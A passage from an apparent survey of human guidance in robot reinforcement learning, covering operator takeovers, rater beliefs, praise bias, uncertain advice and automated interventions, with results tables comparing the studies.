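Here r is the task reward, and b is zero when the robot is in control. The policy follows the optimistic estimate, but both targets take the value of the next state from the task estimate, which contains no bonuses. If there were only one estimate, a bonus of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 would add 0.099 to the value of the action that provoked the takeover, and almost as much to the action before it. Using two estimates prevents both gains. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-estimate version got worse as the bonus grew.

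On real robots, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the methods it was compared with and needed almost 30% less human effort. The clearest comparison is with a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning in the same way but gives no bonus. A two-armed robot put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials when trained with Q-OIL, and in none when trained with the other method. In ten trials of pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% with Q-OIL and 30% with the other method. With flawless simulated corrections, however, most methods did well and plain imitation was competitive.

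Takeovers are harder still on a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wears a virtual reality headset and controls the robot's body and hands through motion capture. The operator has to match the robot's pose before taking over and cannot feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators began takeovers by hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position.

HG-DAgger, which imitated entire recordings of human interventions, did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often hesitated too. ROVE instead learns a value function to pick out the useful parts of each recording. It subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. If the operator takes over, ROVE applies the failure penalty at the end of the initial fumbling, so that the fumbling doesn't count as part of the recovery.

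The value function also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose half of the recoveries from some position take 100 steps and half take 300. An ordinary average puts the position's value at −200. If outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the value V satisfies

0.9 × (−100 − V) = 0.1 × (V + 300)

which gives V = −120. The estimate is now close to what a competent recovery achieves, so slow recoveries stand out as poor. A lucky recovery also raises it, which is a risk when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

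Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% of 20 trials, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 57% to 87% of 30.

Imitation gave very different results when a program made the corrections. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SimPT*, used a motion planner that knew the exact position of every simulated object. HG-DAgger then had the highest average success rate of four methods across seven tasks, at 82%, compared with 67% for demonstrations alone. The robots and tasks also differed, but the contrast fits the Q-OIL results. Imitation works less well with hesitant people than tests with a program's clean corrections suggest.

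### What the person cannot see

Guidance can also go wrong because the person giving it lacks information. Someone who sees the highway but not the on-ramp will prefer the run that blocks the ramp. More answers from people who watch the same screen will only confirm the faulty reward.

A person may also see everything, but too late to help. PHIL addressed this by showing a preview of the planned path. The preview helped much more with preference training than with imitation, so the value of a better view depends on the training method.

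### False beliefs about the robot

People judge behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) tested this with an illustrated robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot can use an umbrella to stay dry but may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another a robot on wheels. Each group had 12 people after careless responses were excluded.

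Gong had set the humanoid to spill less often than the wheeled robot, but participants expected it to spill more. On a five-point scale, they rated the risk at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

A false belief of this kind can distort what a program learns from ratings. Suppose someone gives the umbrella a low rating because they expect a spill. A program that assumes they know the true risk must attribute the rating to something else, such as not minding if the robot gets wet. With this assumption, Gong's program inferred that people cared less about keeping the humanoid dry than about keeping the wheeled robot dry, the opposite of what they had said.

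Gong's solution is to estimate the person's preferences and their beliefs about the robot together. The program assumes that a person first imagines how the robot should behave, given both, and then rates each recording by how well it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the imagined policy would choose the robot's action at step i. The program then searches for the preferences and beliefs that best explain all the ratings. In the coffee study, this recovered the right order. In a simulated grid world where the rater believed that "up" and "down" were reversed, it cut the error in the learned reward from 26.7 to 12.2.

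A program needs an accurate model of how a robot behaves to tell a person's false beliefs about it from true ones. A learner trained in a flawed simulator doesn't have one. If the person expects a spill and the simulator predicts none, the person may be right, and a method that treats their expectation as a bias would then discard information the simulator lacks.

### Too much praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was behaving more or less at random. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement.

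A reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards, so frequent praise can make never finishing a task more rewarding than finishing it. If 70% of steps earn 1 and 30% earn −1, the average is 0.4 per step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.75, continuing forever is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.75) = 1.6, more than a single reward of 1 for finishing the cake. Comparisons between two recordings of equal length avoid this problem, because adding the same amount of praise to every step doesn't change which one is better.

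People also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to get the robot to pick it up. The algorithm credited these rewards to whatever the robot had just done. Seventeen of the 18 still taught the task successfully, so both habits slow learning or make it noisier more often than they prevent it.

### Advice from someone who isn't sure

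An adviser can report being uncertain, and the agent can then give the advice less weight. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* tests this with a vehicle crossing a frozen lake, a grid of 144 squares, a fifth of them holes. The vehicle earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Before training, the adviser rates some squares from −2 to 2, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1.

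The ratings change the vehicle's initial probability of choosing each move. Each of the four directions starts at 25%. If one leads to a hole that the adviser has rated −2, its probability falls to 0% when u is 0, to 14% when u is 0.4, and only to 22% when u is 0.8.

The table shows how often the vehicle reached the goal over 10,000 training episodes, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, it did so in 7% of episodes.

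| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 11% |

At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the difference between the advised and unadvised vehicles was no longer statistically significant. The adviser was one of the researchers, who could see the whole map. The experiment assigned the uncertainty artificially, and the advice was equally good at every level. It therefore measured how much an agent loses by distrusting good advice, but did not test how much confident bad advice would harm it. The reward already described the task correctly, so the advice only made learning faster.

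### Paying for attention

Guidance takes more of a person's time than the steering alone. While the two-armed robot learned the backpack task with Q-OIL, its operator controlled 18% of the steps but had to watch all of them, or more than five minutes of attention for each minute of steering. Similarly, the 2.4 minutes of thumb movements that taught ReDex to flip a block do not include the time spent watching, resetting the scene and starting again.

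Training time also depends heavily on the set-up. HIL-SERL took about five hours to learn to insert a USB plug in Wang and Wang's experiments, but six minutes on a USB insertion task in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The six-minute test did not vary the starting positions, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

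Liu and colleagues give fatigue, uneven reaction times and labour costs as reasons to do without an operator, but measure none of them. Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, as participants noticed that the robot was learning, although they had expected feedback to decline during a session. Those were short, paid sessions of a game, and an operator who watches a robot arm all day may well behave differently.

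None of the experiments described so far directly tested whether the hours people spend on guidance would be better spent on the simulator or the reward function, but some give a rough idea. In TRANSIC, a small amount of work on the simulated side, matching 59 pairs of real and simulated camera views, helped a great deal. For driving conventions, the comparison favours human data, since half an hour of recordings supplied much of what Gigaflow's designers wrote into nine separately tuned reward terms.

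How often a repair can be reused also matters. Suppose engineers need 40 hours to model a gripper's friction properly, while an operator needs two hours of corrections for each new task. Corrections take less time in total for fewer than 20 tasks, and the better simulator takes less for more than 20. For a reward function, the quickest repair may be to write the missing term as soon as someone can name it.

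### Replacing the operator with a program

AutoSERL, Liu and colleagues' method, replaces the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. A window of positions slides along the demonstrated path as the robot practises. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from the window, a program moves it back to the window, unless that would mean going backwards along the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening.

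The researchers measured the training time each method needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 trials. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations and had an operator throughout.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
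| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The robot also improved on its demonstration, learning to insert the power plug in 54 steps after being shown a deliberately roundabout route of 99. But automatic help can do harm. Without the recovery rule, the program sometimes guided the robot into places where it got stuck, and the robot learned more slowly than with no interventions. In the drawer task, performance eventually declined if the program never stopped intervening.

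AutoSERL still needs a person to give the demonstration, choose two recovery points on it and judge whether each attempt succeeded. Judging the attempts keeps someone near the robot, although it takes less skill than steering. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that rules drawn from one demonstrated path won't cover tasks that can fail in many ways. The method trains on real hardware with a correct reward, so it automates the kind of help that speeds up learning, and it has no way to detect a wrong reward.

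SimPT moves the interventions into a simulator. Language model agents read the code of a simulated task and divide it into stages, with a test for each stage based on the exact state of the simulation. As the robot works, the system saves a snapshot at each stage. If the attempt fails, the motion planner tries to finish the task from the most advanced snapshot, then from earlier ones. The planner rescued 98.9% of failed attempts. When snapshots were saved every 50 steps instead, it rescued 93.4% and took four times as many tries.

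This works only in simulation, because it requires a world that can be rewound and whose every detail is known. The planner's corrections can't account for anything the simulator leaves out, and they would repeat any error in its physics. Someone also has to write the task, its success test and the planner's instructions.

Wang and colleagues use the system mainly to develop better training methods before trying them on a robot. They modified RECAP, which trains a value model to label which actions moved a task forward. In their version, the model never labels recordings it was trained on, and a filter smooths its predictions. These changes raised average success in simulation from 76.5% to 79.4%, and success on a real robot that plugs in a network cable from 18 to 24 out of 25 trials. Both versions learned from the same recordings, which included 200 human demonstrations and 802 attempts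 with human takeovers. The simulator saved people work while the researchers were choosing a method, but training the real robot took as much human help as before.

### Who guided what

The table compares the main studies by the source of the guidance and the part of the specification that was flawed. Researchers have mostly used people and real robots to test repairs for faulty physics. To test repairs for missing information and faulty rewards, they have mostly used programs and simulated tasks, with a few small exceptions. Several recent robot studies had no flaw in the specification, so their gains reflect faster learning or better use of the guidance.

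| Study | Source of guidance | Where tested | What was flawed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSIC | People | Real robot arm | Physics and sensing | Success from 36% to 81% |
| ReDex | People | Real robot hand | Physics of contact | Successful flips from 14% to 86% |
| Blind-spot models | Program | Two modified games | Observations | About half the loss, with requests for help 14 to 21% of the time |
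| Carroll and colleagues | Recordings of people | Video game with real partners | Simulated partner | Higher scores in three of five kitchens |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 30 minutes of human driving | Simulator with replayed traffic | Reward and other drivers | At-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | Messages from real users | Writing tasks with 283 people | Simulated user | Preferred to the untrained assistant 58% of the time |
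| Preference-Based Reward Repair | Program | Four simulated tasks | Reward | Better than the reference policy on all four |
| ICoPro | Programs, and people in a small study | Simulated highway and Atari games | Reward | With people, near-top speed on the highway, but crashes in 22% of episodes |
| OHP-RL | People | Real robot arm | Reward, in one task | Learned to press a bell without tipping it over |
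| Gong | People | Illustrated coffee robot | Rater's beliefs | Recovered the right order of preferences |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | People | Simulated and real robots | Nothing | Success 10 to 50% higher than with rival methods |
| *ROVE* | People | Real humanoid robot | Nothing | Success from 45% to 80% and from 57% to 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | Program based on one human demonstration | Real robot arms | Nothing | Full success on six tasks in 8 to 45 minutes |
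| Wang and colleagues | Program in simulation, people on the robot | Simulated and real robots | Nothing | Cable insertion from 72% to 96%, with the same human data |
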